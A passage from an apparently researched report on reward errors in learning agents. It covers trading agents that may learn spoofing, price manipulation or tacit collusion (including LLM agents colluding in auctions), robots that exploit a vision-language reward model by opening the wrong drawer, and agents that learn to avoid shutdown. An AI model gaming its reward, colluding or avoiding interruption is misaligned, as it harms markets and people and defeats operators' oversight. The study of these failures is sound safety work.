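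Byrd concludes that both guided agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof. The scores support this, but the last column gives some reason for doubt, because the fast traders lost nearly 50 times as much to the guided agents as to the agent that could only buy, sell and wait. This may be because passive orders allow a much better honest strategy, or because the guided agents found a way to mislead the fast traders that doesn't resemble the handwritten spoofer the detector learned from. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because Byrd equates spoofing with a high detector score, and accepts that the method can inhibit only behaviour the detector recognises.

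The two methods could also differ in what the agent learns. Changing the reward corrects part of the error, to the extent that the detector is accurate, while changing the choice of action leaves the reward as it was, so an agent that tries spoofing can still learn that it is profitable. Byrd did not test either agent with the detector switched off, which would have shown whether either would still spoof.

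The comparison between agents with the same reward and different order types carries over to real markets, but the dollar figures should not be. The ten fast traders never learned from their losses, whereas real firms losing hundreds of thousands of dollars a day would change their strategy or leave. The experimental agent also had a far faster connection to the exchange than any of the ten. The simulation made detection easier too, because it labelled every spoofing sequence correctly. Byrd cites earlier work in which a spoofing agent learned to avoid detection by disguising its activity as market making, the legitimate business of offering to buy and sell at the same time.

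### How much profit a size cap leaves

An agent can manipulate prices without cancelling orders. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) study an agent that raises the price by buying and then sells at the higher price. This is profitable only if selling lowers the price by less than buying raised it.

In their model, an order for v shares permanently moves the price by $\theta v^{\delta}$, up for a purchase and down for a sale. The exponent δ is between 0 and 1, so a larger order moves the price further, but less than proportionally. They set δ to 0.1, so an order six times as large moves the price only about 20 percent further, and a trader can gain by buying in many small orders and selling in a few large ones. Each order also has an immediate cost. A buyer of v shares pays κv more per share than the current price, and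 a seller receives κv less.

Suppose the agent has T steps. It buys x shares in each of the first n steps and sells them all in equal amounts over the remaining T − n steps, so each sale is nx/(T − n) shares.

The first purchase raises the price of the n − 1 purchases still to come, which hurts the agent. It also raises the price of all nx shares the agent will later sell, which helps. The net effect is a gain on x shares. For the second purchase it is a gain on 2x shares, and so on up to nx. Adding these up gives n(n + 1)x/2 shares, each gaining $\theta x^{\delta}$. The sales work against the agent in the same way, since each one lowers the price of the sales after it. The expected profit is therefore

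$$\frac{nx}{2}\left[(n+1)\,\theta x^{\delta}-(T-n-1)\,\theta\Big(\frac{nx}{T-n}\Big)^{\delta}\right]-\kappa\left[nx^2+\frac{n^2x^2}{T-n}\right]$$

The starting price drops out because the agent buys and sells the same number of shares. Random price movements drop out because they average zero. Everything in the first part is proportional to x times $x^{\delta}$, and everything in the second part is proportional to x². Collecting the constants gives

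$$E(x)=A\,x^{1+\delta}-B\,x^{2}$$

with

$$A=\frac{n\theta}{2}\left[(n+1)-(T-n-1)\Big(\frac{n}{T-n}\Big)^{\delta}\right],\qquad B=\kappa\left[n+\frac{n^2}{T-n}\right]$$

Tsaknaki and colleagues use T = 21, θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003. The best plan of this kind buys in 18 steps and sells in three, so each sale is six times as large as each purchase. For this plan, A is about 0.01495 and B is 0.0378. Setting the derivative of E to zero gives a preferred purchase of about 0.184 per step, in the model's units of volume, and an expected profit of about 0.00104.

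Now cap the agent at a tenth of its preferred size. The gain from moving the price falls to $0.1^{1.1}$, or 7.9 percent, of what it was. The trading cost falls to 1 percent. At the preferred size, the cost used up 55 percent of the gain, so the share of the profit that survives is

$$\frac{0.0794-0.55\times 0.01}{0.45}\approx 0.164$$

The agent keeps about 16 percent of the profit. A cap at half the preferred size leaves 73 percent, and a cap at a hundredth leaves 1.4 percent. No cap above zero eliminates the profit, because the cost shrinks faster than the gain as trade size falls. The strategy loses money above about 1.9 times the preferred size, but a cap would remove those trades first.

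The 16 percent figure applies if the agent keeps to its original timetable. If the cap applies to each order, the large sales breach it, and the agent can do better by buying in 15 steps and selling in six. If the cap applies to the total holding, the agent can do better by buying in 20 steps and selling everything in the last step. Either way, it keeps roughly a fifth of the original profit.

A size cap also raises the manipulation's profit per share traded. An agent trading a tenth of the volume earns 16 percent of the profit, or about 64 percent more per share. If the fund also limited daily volume, its agent would earn more within that limit from ten small rounds than from one large one, provided nobody else in the market noticed the pattern.

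These results depend on the shape of the price response. If δ were 1, impact would be proportional to order size, and the same strategy would lose money at every size with these values of θ and κ. The model also has no fixed charge per order. Such a charge would make very small rounds unprofitable, so a low enough cap would remove the incentive.

### Whether a learning agent finds the strategy

A profitable manipulation does no harm if the agent never discovers it. Tsaknaki and colleagues trained an agent with a standard deep reinforcement learning method for 500 simulated trading periods. The agent observed only the time, its holding and the current price, and it learned to buy for the first 20 steps and sell everything in the last. They compared the agent with a statistical approach that was given the correct form of the market model but had to estimate θ, κ and δ from data.

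The outcome depended on volatility, the size of the random price movements. At 0.002, the learning agent made a statistically significant profit, but the statistical approach did better when it had ten times as much data. At 0.003, the learning agent made more than the statistical approach even when the latter had ten times as much data. At 0.0168, no method made a significant profit over 1,000 test runs, including two that used the true parameters. The researchers estimated this highest setting from the price of Microsoft shares, which makes it the most realistic.

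This is reassuring about what such an agent is likely to learn from 500 periods of trading, but the incentive remains. Volatility doesn't appear in the formula for expected profit, so the manipulation is worth the same on average in a noisy market as in a calm one, although the profit is very hard to see in the noise. At the highest volatility, the results of the two-speed strategy had a standard deviation of about 0.144, more than a hundred times the expected profit. Detecting a profit that small at the usual level of statistical significance would take about 77,000 runs. Under the cap at a tenth of the preferred size, the random variation falls to 10 percent of its uncapped level while the profit falls only to 16 percent, so about 28,000 runs would be enough. The cap therefore makes the manipulation less profitable but slightly easier to detect from trading results, both for the agent and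 for anyone auditing it.

The reward's definition is another reason to be careful with the learning result. The reward at each step is the price times the number of shares bought, minus a trading cost. Buying therefore scores well immediately, and the agent has to sell at the end because it must finish with no shares. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first, and they acknowledge that the direction follows from the reward. It's therefore unclear how much of the pattern of buying and then selling comes from the agent learning that its own purchases raise the price, and how much comes from the reward and the required final sale.

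### Collusion within ordinary limits

Several agents can also harm a market together, even if none of them breaks a limit or manipulates the price alone. In tacit collusion, competitors settle on outcomes that hurt their customers or trading partners without agreeing to do so.

The review *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a simulation by Dou and colleagues in which speculators with private information each learned to trade for their own profit and ended up under-reacting to what they knew. An informed trader that trades aggressively reveals its information through the price, which reduces everyone's profits, including its own. By holding back, the agents kept profits above the competitive level but made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. A maximum order size cannot prevent this behaviour, because the agents are trading too little.

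The same study found a second route, in which agents that learn in similar ways share the same biases and reach a collusive outcome by mistake. The difference matters for prevention. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that collusion depends on how agents would react if one of them stopped cooperating, which profits alone can't reveal. The paper proposes an audit that includes placebo agents that can't collude, to show what the market looks like without strategy, and agents known to punish defectors, to check that the audit can detect them. The audit also changes the units of measurement, such as the currency. This should not affect a real equilibrium, so a change in the outcome suggests that the agents are following a fixed rule.

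*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports that bidding agents learned to keep profits above the competitive level, although nobody had instructed or designed them to collude. The outcomes met several independent criteria for tacit collusion, particularly when the network's capacity limits were binding. These are physical limits on the grid, not caps on the agents, but the result is still a warning that tighter constraints don't always produce better behaviour. The paper calls its results an alarm bell, not a conclusive finding. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) studies optimal execution, where agents have to buy or sell a large block of shares over time, and looks for both extra profit and the behaviour that sustains coordination.

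Agents built on language models can also coordinate by talking to each other. The same review describes simulated auctions in which selling agents tended to collude more when they could communicate directly. This tendency also varied between models and changed with instructions about oversight and urgency.

Whether collusion counts as reward hacking depends on what the agent's owner wants. If the owner is happy to take the extra profit, the agent is working as intended and the harm falls on everyone else. If the owner wants only profit from fair competition, the reward is wrong in the same way as in Byrd's experiment, and no limit on order size, position or daily volume corrects it. Competition law may not cover agents that collude without an agreement, because it targets agreements between people.

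### What is known about live trading systems

Very little public evidence exists about reward errors in live trading agents. Byrd used simulations, as did Tsaknaki and colleagues and the studies of collusion in trading. Trading firms have commercial reasons to keep an agent's reward secret. Public market data is also anonymous, as Byrd notes, so outsiders cannot link a trader's orders into the sequence that would reveal spoofing.

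Regulators see more, but their published findings concern controls and conduct. FINRA's list of failings covers unreasonable thresholds, missing documentation, poor oversight of outside vendors and failure to review trades for possible manipulation. None of the items concerns what an algorithm was trained to maximise. This is weak evidence that misspecified rewards are rare, since examiners who check thresholds and paperwork would be unlikely to find one.

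Enforcement cases have a similar gap. US law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades, and the regulator's guidance excludes merely reckless trading. Byrd suggests that an agent that learned to spoof by accident might therefore not be breaking the rule. Even a successful case would establish what the orders were and what someone intended, but not necessarily the reward that led an algorithm to place them.

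ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) followed a review prompted by the 2022 crash in Nordic shares, which a Citigroup order error set off. It recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after retraining its machine-learning components, using it in new markets or changing its risk thresholds. The list of changes that may call for retesting has no separate entry for a change to the reward. The briefing also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a large untested change. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the underlying EU rules don't explicitly mention AI, although ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence in their annual self-assessments.

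## Restricted workspaces for robots

Limiting a robot's force or speed reduces the harm that any one action can do, much like an order-size limit on a trading agent. But a robot's operator can also control what the robot encounters, which a fund can't do for its agent in a public market. In a well-run work cell, for example, the bins stay in place and the parts arrive the same way up. Engineers usually install these measures together, but they have very different effects when the reward is wrong.

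### What force and reach limits leave alone

The simplest measure is a fence with a gate that stops the arm when somebody opens it. Where people have to work beside the robot, software can limit its speed and how hard it presses on anything it touches. Sensors can also track the nearest person so that the arm slows and then stops as they approach.

The main international standard for these measures is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in early 2025. According to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025), Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for the integrators that build robots into working cells. Part 1 now sorts robots into two classes and, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, specifies a test for the maximum force of Class I robots. The revision also includes the requirements for people and robots that share a workspace, which were previously in a separate document. Machine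 Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that Part 2 now explicitly covers the parts a robot handles, its intended use and its safeguards, which the 2011 edition only implied.

These rules exist to prevent injuries, and a reward error may not injure anyone. The warehouse robot could meet every requirement, moving slowly and gently behind a fence, and still spend all day waving its gripper through the light beam. A low force cap might even make this worse by slowing the robot's intended work more than the exploit, since lifting a heavy parcel takes far more force than waving an empty gripper.

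A controlled layout can remove a harmful action, whereas the force cap doesn't even limit how often the robot can take it. Suppose the robot's reward comes from a camera that gives a point for any parcel in any bin, whatever the address on the label. With ten parcels and ten bins in reach, the robot can earn the maximum reward by dropping everything in the nearest bin. If a conveyor delivers one parcel at a time and shutters leave only the correct bin open, the camera still gives a point regardless of the address, but no parcel can end up in the wrong bin. This is equivalent to deleting the harmful action in the three-action example.

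### A robot that opened the wrong drawer

Rewards that come from cameras are increasingly common in robotics. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) explain in *RoboReward* that the alternatives are labelling every attempt by hand or writing rules that take a lot of trial and error to get right. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, can instead score how well the attempt in a video fulfils an instruction. Lee and colleagues tested 22 of these models on videos of real robots, found that none excelled across tasks, and trained their own. In simulation, more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

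Results on physical robots also look good. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that success on four tasks rose from about 30 percent to about 90 percent within 200 attempts. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports improved policies on four physical tasks with two types of robot. Both studies covered only a few tasks, none on a production line, and mainly measured how often the robot succeeded.

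Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *CRITICHACK* what that measure can miss. They told a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

The reward came from Robometer, a model that takes eight frames of video and estimates the probability that the robot has carried out the instruction. Luo, Xu and colleagues started with a policy that had learned from demonstrations and trained it further on Robometer's score, in 40 rounds of 126 attempts. They repeated this with different random seeds. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy on the simulator's own measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. They then ran the trained policies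 on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Reward used in training | Right drawer (simulation) | Wrong drawer (simulation) | Right drawer (real arm) | Wrong drawer (real arm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, other drawers put back | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

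(The last row is a repair, explained below.)

Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. On the real arm, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than those trained on true completion. The 95 percent interval for that gap is about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

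RoboReward-8B, which Lee and colleagues built, had the same effect, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. This is more surprising than the Robometer result because Lee and colleagues had deliberately trained their models on videos paired with instructions that were nearly right.

A fence or a force cap would have made no difference here, since opening the upper drawer takes much the same movement as opening the middle one. The usual checks would also have missed the problem. The success rate rose from 17 to 27 percent, and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time when both came from the starting policy. That figure drops to 54 percent, barely better than chance, when the failure involves the wrong drawer. Overall accuracy stays high because in most failures the robot gets almost nowhere, which is easy to recognise.

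Luo, Xu and colleagues also rescored the same videos under different instructions. With "pick up the cup", every score fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", videos of the robot opening the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than videos of it opening the top one (0.60). Robometer can evidently recognise a drawer being opened but can't reliably match the drawer to the instruction, which would never matter in a cabinet with one working drawer.

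### Why wrong-drawer openings increased

Training made a failure more common even though Robometer scored it slightly below success. This happened because an outcome becomes more common when it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace, even if another outcome scores higher still.

Luo, Xu and colleagues derive this for an agent with the same kind of penalty as in Goldilocks' Law, for moving away from its starting policy. Let λ be the weight on the reward relative to the penalty. If $p_0(c)$ is the share of the starting policy's attempts that end in outcome c, the best policy for a given λ produces that outcome with probability

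$$p_\lambda(c)=\frac{p_0(c)\;\mathbb{E}_0\!\left[e^{\lambda r}\mid c\right]}{\sum_k p_0(k)\;\mathbb{E}_0\!\left[e^{\lambda r}\mid k\right]}$$

Here r is the score of an attempt, and $\mathbb{E}_0[\,\cdot\mid c]$ averages over the starting policy's attempts that ended in c. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and differentiating at λ = 0 gives the effect of a small amount of optimisation:

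$$\frac{d\log p_\lambda(c)}{d\lambda}\Big|_{\lambda=0}=\mathbb{E}_0[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}_0[r]$$

So the outcome grows if its average score is above the average for all attempts, and shrinks if it is below.

In the drawer task, the starting policy's successes scored 0.64 on average, its wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all its attempts 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt received the average score for its outcome and λ were 2, successes would rise from 17 to 30 percent of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 percent, while the remaining failures would fall from 69 to 47 percent. Successes would gain more, but both increases would come from the decline in the same group of low-scoring attempts.

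Individual attempts followed this pattern. In five training runs from a different starting policy, Luo, Xu and colleagues compared each test attempt before and after training. Of the attempts that had first failed in some way other than a wrong-drawer failure, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. The formula only approximates this kind of training, because it shifts probability among behaviours the policy already has, whereas real training also produces new ones. Applied to the actual scores from the main experiment, the formula predicted a 7.2-point increase in wrong-drawer failures, and the measured increase over eight runs was 10.2 points.

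Stronger optimisation made the error much easier to see. In a simpler version of the experiment, the agent could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each of which steered the policy towards particular movements. Even in this tiny action space, some options reliably led to the wrong drawer. In one run the agent settled on those options, and its successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 test attempts while its wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. This happened because wrong-drawer attempts received the very highest scores. Among nearly 21,000 attempts collected in a related experiment, 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest had opened the wrong drawer. The milder training was harder to judge because it also made the robot better at its job.

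### The same reward with two cubes swapped

In a second simulated task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations in which people stacked the decoy half the time, and it chose between the cubes mainly by their position. When the robot stacked the decoy, it therefore did so instead of stacking the target, so the relevant scores are those for stacking each cube.

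Robometer gave higher scores when the robot took a cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube was there. When a nearly red decoy was in that position, stacking the decoy scored 0.67 on average and stacking the target scored 0.55. Luo, Xu and colleagues predicted that training would increase the share of wrong stacks, and it rose from 20 to 69 percent.

They then swapped the cubes. A target stack now scored 0.73 and a decoy stack 0.52, and wrong stacks fell from 18 percent to zero after training. In a third version, the target went back to the first position, but training alternated between the nearly red decoy and a blue one. A blue cube stacked from the second position scored only 0.17. The policy chose one position for both decoys, so the target's position scored higher overall. Wrong stacks again fell to zero, even with the nearly red decoy that had caused the problem in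 the first version. Success reached 88 and 84 percent in these two versions. Luo, Xu and colleagues had made all three predictions before training.

The robot, the instruction and Robometer were the same throughout. The reward looked sound or faulty depending on how the cubes were placed and which other cube the robot encountered in training. An engineer who had seen only the second version would have observed no failures and had no reason to suspect the reward.

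That record would also be weak evidence about the policy. A robot that had learned to recognise the red cube would do well, but so would one that had learned to take whatever is in the second position. Each policy's test used the same placement as its training, so nobody knows what these policies would do if someone swapped the cubes. The starting policy chose by position, so it would be unsurprising if they often picked up the decoy. The habit of putting objects back in the same place would hide this error, rather than any fence, cap or stop.

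Luo, Xu and colleagues propose a repair that also depends on layout, but it restores the layout in the images Robometer receives, not on the tabletop. After each simulated attempt, they copied the scene, moved every object the instruction didn't mention back to where it had started, and rendered the video frames again. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new frames showed the drawer in its original position, so the attempt earned little reward. Wrong-drawer failures fell to about the same level as with training on true completion, as the last row of the table shows. In the first stacking version, wrong stacks fell from 20 percent to zero.

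A cruder rule gave no reward if any other object had moved more than 1 mm. The starting policy had nudged another drawer by more than that in 85 of its 88 successes, and training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. The better repair needs a simulator that can put objects back, so it works only when training takes place in simulation.

### Cooling systems in real buildings

The drawer and cube experiments cover two tasks, only one of which was tested on the real arm. Learned controllers have a longer public record in cooling systems, where they operated under strict limits from the start.

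*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that took direct control of cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, it predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose those that would use the least energy while meeting its safety constraints. A local control system then checked the choice against its own constraints. Operators could switch back to the ordinary rule-based controls at any time. Google confined the system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller energy savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The system still saved around 30 percent on average.

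This system may not have used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it without a public primary source that rules out ordinary predictive control. The survey does count a successor that DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tested on a university campus and in a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9 percent on the campus and 13 percent in the commercial building, compared with Trane's own controls, over three months at each site.

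Other companies have used learned controllers. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that supply fans used 20 percent less energy in one pilot region. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists deployments at telecoms sites and in gas turbines, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21 percent in a production data centre.

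The reward in the two-building experiment was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step, so switching the cooling plant off would have maximized it. Everything else the building managers wanted had to come from constraints, 59 on the agent's actions and 24 on the sensor readings that should follow. For example, chiller temperatures had to stay between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C). Luo, Paduraru and colleagues had considered putting penalties in the reward instead, but found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the buildings.

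The designers put part of the true objective in the reward and the rest in the constraints, so the limits weren't hiding a mistake in the reward. This is a sensible approach when nobody knows how to write the full reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes supporting work in which training the agent on examples and correcting its actions after it chose them together reduced overheating far more than adjusting the reward did.

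Writing the constraints then becomes the difficult part, as Laidlaw and colleagues warned. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues found that managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable but could not list every constraint in advance. Some of the constraints they wrote conflicted, so the agent had no permitted action and had to hand control back to the ordinary system. Others forbade settings that the ordinary system used routinely. The team discovered these errors when the agent stopped producing actions, or when they compared its decisions with the ordinary system's.

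All of these limits were too tight, which is easier to find than a missing limit because the agent runs out of permitted actions. When a limit is missing, the agent instead saves a little more energy, and somebody has to notice that its method is unacceptable.

One of the agent's savings shows how hard that can be. The water could be no warmer than 45°F (about 7°C), as measured by a sensor in the main supply pipe. Each chiller controlled its temperature using its own sensor, which in some cases read 2°F higher than the one in the pipe. When such a chiller was set to 45°F, the pipe sensor read 43°F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe reading to 45°F and avoided some unnecessary cooling.

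Luo, Paduraru and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it was an improvement if the main sensor was accurate. If the chiller's sensor was the accurate one, the water was 2°F too warm while the records showed perfect compliance. The agent's behaviour, its reward and the recorded temperature would be the same in both cases.

Restricted behaviour also concealed a fault in the model that the agent used to predict energy use. The historical data came from the rule-based system, which rarely varied some of its settings. The model learned to ignore those settings and rely on conditions such as the weather, and it still predicted the historical data well. It failed only when the agent used it to compare different settings. The engineers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as they expected. They later trained the model only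 on data from the agent's own, more varied control, even though they had about ten times as much data from the rule-based system.

None of these accounts describes a reward error that caused harm. But the companies were reporting on their own systems, and Google's figures come from a deliberately narrow operating range, so we can infer little from them about a wider one. The accounts are still decent evidence that a limited reward, explicit constraints and close attention from engineers can work for a well-understood plant.

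### When the workspace changes

A fixed workspace can be a real solution for a fixed task. In a small cell, an engineer may be able to list every possible outcome and check the reward for each. If the upper drawer is locked, a reward that can't distinguish the drawers is good enough, and a lock is much cheaper than a better reward model. A policy that has stopped learning should also continue to behave as it did in testing, as long as the cell doesn't change.

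In the stacking experiment, a reward that had eliminated wrong stacks produced them most of the time once two cubes swapped positions. A factory that relies on its layout to prevent such errors would therefore have to treat the position of each object as part of the safety case, and use fixtures that prevent a swap.

New objects are harder to rule out because factories change their products. A cell that has handled one red part for years may start to receive a second part in a similar colour. The 2025 standard explicitly covers the parts a robot handles, so a new part changes something within its scope, but the assessment concerns injuries. An integrator could confirm that the new part has no sharp edges and that the arm still moves slowly enough without checking whether the reward can distinguish the two parts.

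People also change things without meaning to. In the drawer experiment, the upper drawer began each trial partly open, at a marked position, as a careless colleague might leave it. Rewording an instruction can also matter if the robot is still learning from a reward based on instructions. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, scored videos of real robots under several wordings of the same instruction. One video got 1 out of 5 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 out of 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

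GPT-5.1 gave 30 percent of the videos both a failing and a passing score when the instructions were reworded to describe the goal instead of the action, or the reverse. RoboReward-8B did so for 11 percent, so specialised training helps a great deal but doesn't remove the problem. The problem would stay hidden in a robot cell that always uses the same wording, but it might appear when a new shift supervisor phrases the job differently.

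Operators lose much of their control over the layout outside factories. According to ISO (2025), Part 2 of the standard doesn't apply where the public or non-working adults have access. Strangers move objects around in shops and station concourses, so a robot moved from its cell to one of these places loses both the controlled layout and the standard's coverage.

Even a sealed plant room changes over time. In the two-building experiment, dirt and mineral deposits gradually made the chillers less efficient, until cleaning restored them. The temperature sensors drifted, and their readings jumped after recalibration. If a technician had corrected the chiller sensor that read 2°F too high, a 47°F setting that had kept the supply water at its limit would have put it 2°F above that limit. The agent retrained every day, but it would have needed new data to learn that the setting no longer worked.

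## Kill switches and automatic blocks

Unlike a position limit or a fence, a kill switch or an automatic block acts only when something goes wrong or seems about to, so an agent can run for months without triggering one. If the agent triggers one during training, that event becomes part of the experience it learns from.

Legislators are mostly concerned with whether developers can stop an AI system. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that in July 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. A developer could meet that requirement without knowing how halts during training affect what a system learns.

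### From a measurement to a halt

These devices all compare a measured quantity, such as the day's losses or the distance to the nearest person, with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the device blocks the agent's next action, substitutes another one, or halts the agent.

A loss stop measures harm that has already happened, while a shield is meant to predict it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. The tank can therefore gain 6 litres before the valve can close again, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. Within such limits, the agent can learn which water levels use the least energy.

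When outcomes depend partly on chance, the shield uses probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines an action's risk as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows any action whose risk is within a threshold, such as 5 percent over the next 15 steps. If every action exceeds the threshold, it allows only the least risky. It can remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses, or replace a forbidden choice afterward.

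These forecasts depend on a model of the environment. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shields can allow violations if they rely on single best estimates of probabilities learned from data. Designers must also decide what counts as unsafe, and their rule may have little to do with the reward. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) mentions a car whose reward concerns arriving with enough fuel but whose safety rule covers only collisions. A shield could enforce that rule perfectly and leave an error in the fuel reward uncorrected.

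Pranger and Könighofer say that reinforcement learning researchers have made little use of shields because building one takes considerable expertise. Most of the evidence on how shields affect learning therefore comes from games and small simulated grids.

### What training records when a block fires

In the three-action example, the proxy gives 0 for waiting (a), 1 for an ordinary trade (b) and 3 for pushing up the closing price (c). Suppose the fund trains its agent with a shield that replaces c with waiting. Each time the agent proposes c, the shield makes it wait and it receives a reward of 0. The fund has to choose which action its training software credits with that reward.

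| What the software records when the agent proposes c | Agent's estimate of c | What the agent ends up proposing |
|---|---|---|
| c, with the reward for waiting | 0 | b |
| c, with a penalty of 1 | −1 | b |
| Only the action carried out (a) | Whatever it was at the start | b or c |
| Only the action carried out, but the block occasionally fails | 3 | c |

The third row depends on an arbitrary choice of starting estimates. If every estimate starts at 0, the agent soon prefers b. But programmers sometimes start all estimates high to encourage exploration. If c starts at 5, the agent will keep proposing it forever, because it never gets any experience that would lower the estimate.

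In the last row, the agent learns the exploit from the few times the block fails. It then proposes c every day, although the block nearly always stops it.

Alshiekh and colleagues discuss the first two methods and conclude that the shield has to stay on after training with either. A penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, and crediting the blocked action with its replacement's reward can make unsafe actions look good. If the fund's shield replaced c with b instead of waiting, for example, the agent would value both at 1 and have no reason to prefer b.

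### Agents that learn as if nobody will stop them

Engineers can easily install a stop button, but it is harder to ensure that an agent doesn't learn to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. These shutdowns reduce the average reward for going outside to about 0.5, so they may unintentionally teach the robot to stay inside.

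Whether it learns this depends on the algorithm. After each step, Q-learning, the method Byrd used for the trading agent, updates its estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from action a in situation s. The update uses the reward r and the new situation s′:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

Here α controls the size of the update and γ is the discount. Because of the maximum, the update uses the estimated value of the agent's best next action, whatever actually happens. A similar algorithm called Sarsa instead uses the estimate for the action that really came next. If a person shuts the robot down outside, Sarsa includes the shutdown in its estimate of going outside, while Q-learning uses the value of carrying a box. Ignoring the walk and the discount, Sarsa's estimate for going outside would be 0.5 and Q-learning's would be 1.

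Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during learning have no lasting effect on what it learns to do. In the long run, its own policy should be as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa doesn't. In their counterexample, the agent chooses between a reward of 0.9 per step in a place where it is never interrupted and a reward of 1 per step on a route where it might be. If interruptions are frequent enough, a Sarsa agent learns to take the lower reward permanently. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. During an interruption, the modified algorithm updates its estimate with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the operator imposed.

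They also prove a version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They present this as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist being switched off because that would lower its expected reward.

The guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so the button must sometimes fail, although less and less often. Few operators would accept this condition. Under one schedule in the paper, a press could still fail about 7 percent of the time after a million steps. A button that always works may prevent the agent from ever learning what would have happened next, as in the third row of the table above.

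Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward is correct. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends safe interruptibility to several agents and describes it as learning a policy that would collect the most reward if interruptions never happened again. If the reward is wrong, that policy exploits the error. For example, if an operator sometimes stopped a safely interruptible trading agent from pushing up the closing price, the agent would still learn that doing so earned the most reward, and would do it as soon as the interruptions ended.

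### When the action carried out is not the one chosen

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to any device that changes an agent's actions. Standard theory assumes that the agent carries out whatever its policy chooses. They add a function that gives the probability of each action actually happening, which can depend on the situation and on the whole policy. For a simple block, the function is

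$$P_A(a\mid\pi,s)=\begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s)/Z & \text{if } a \text{ is allowed}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

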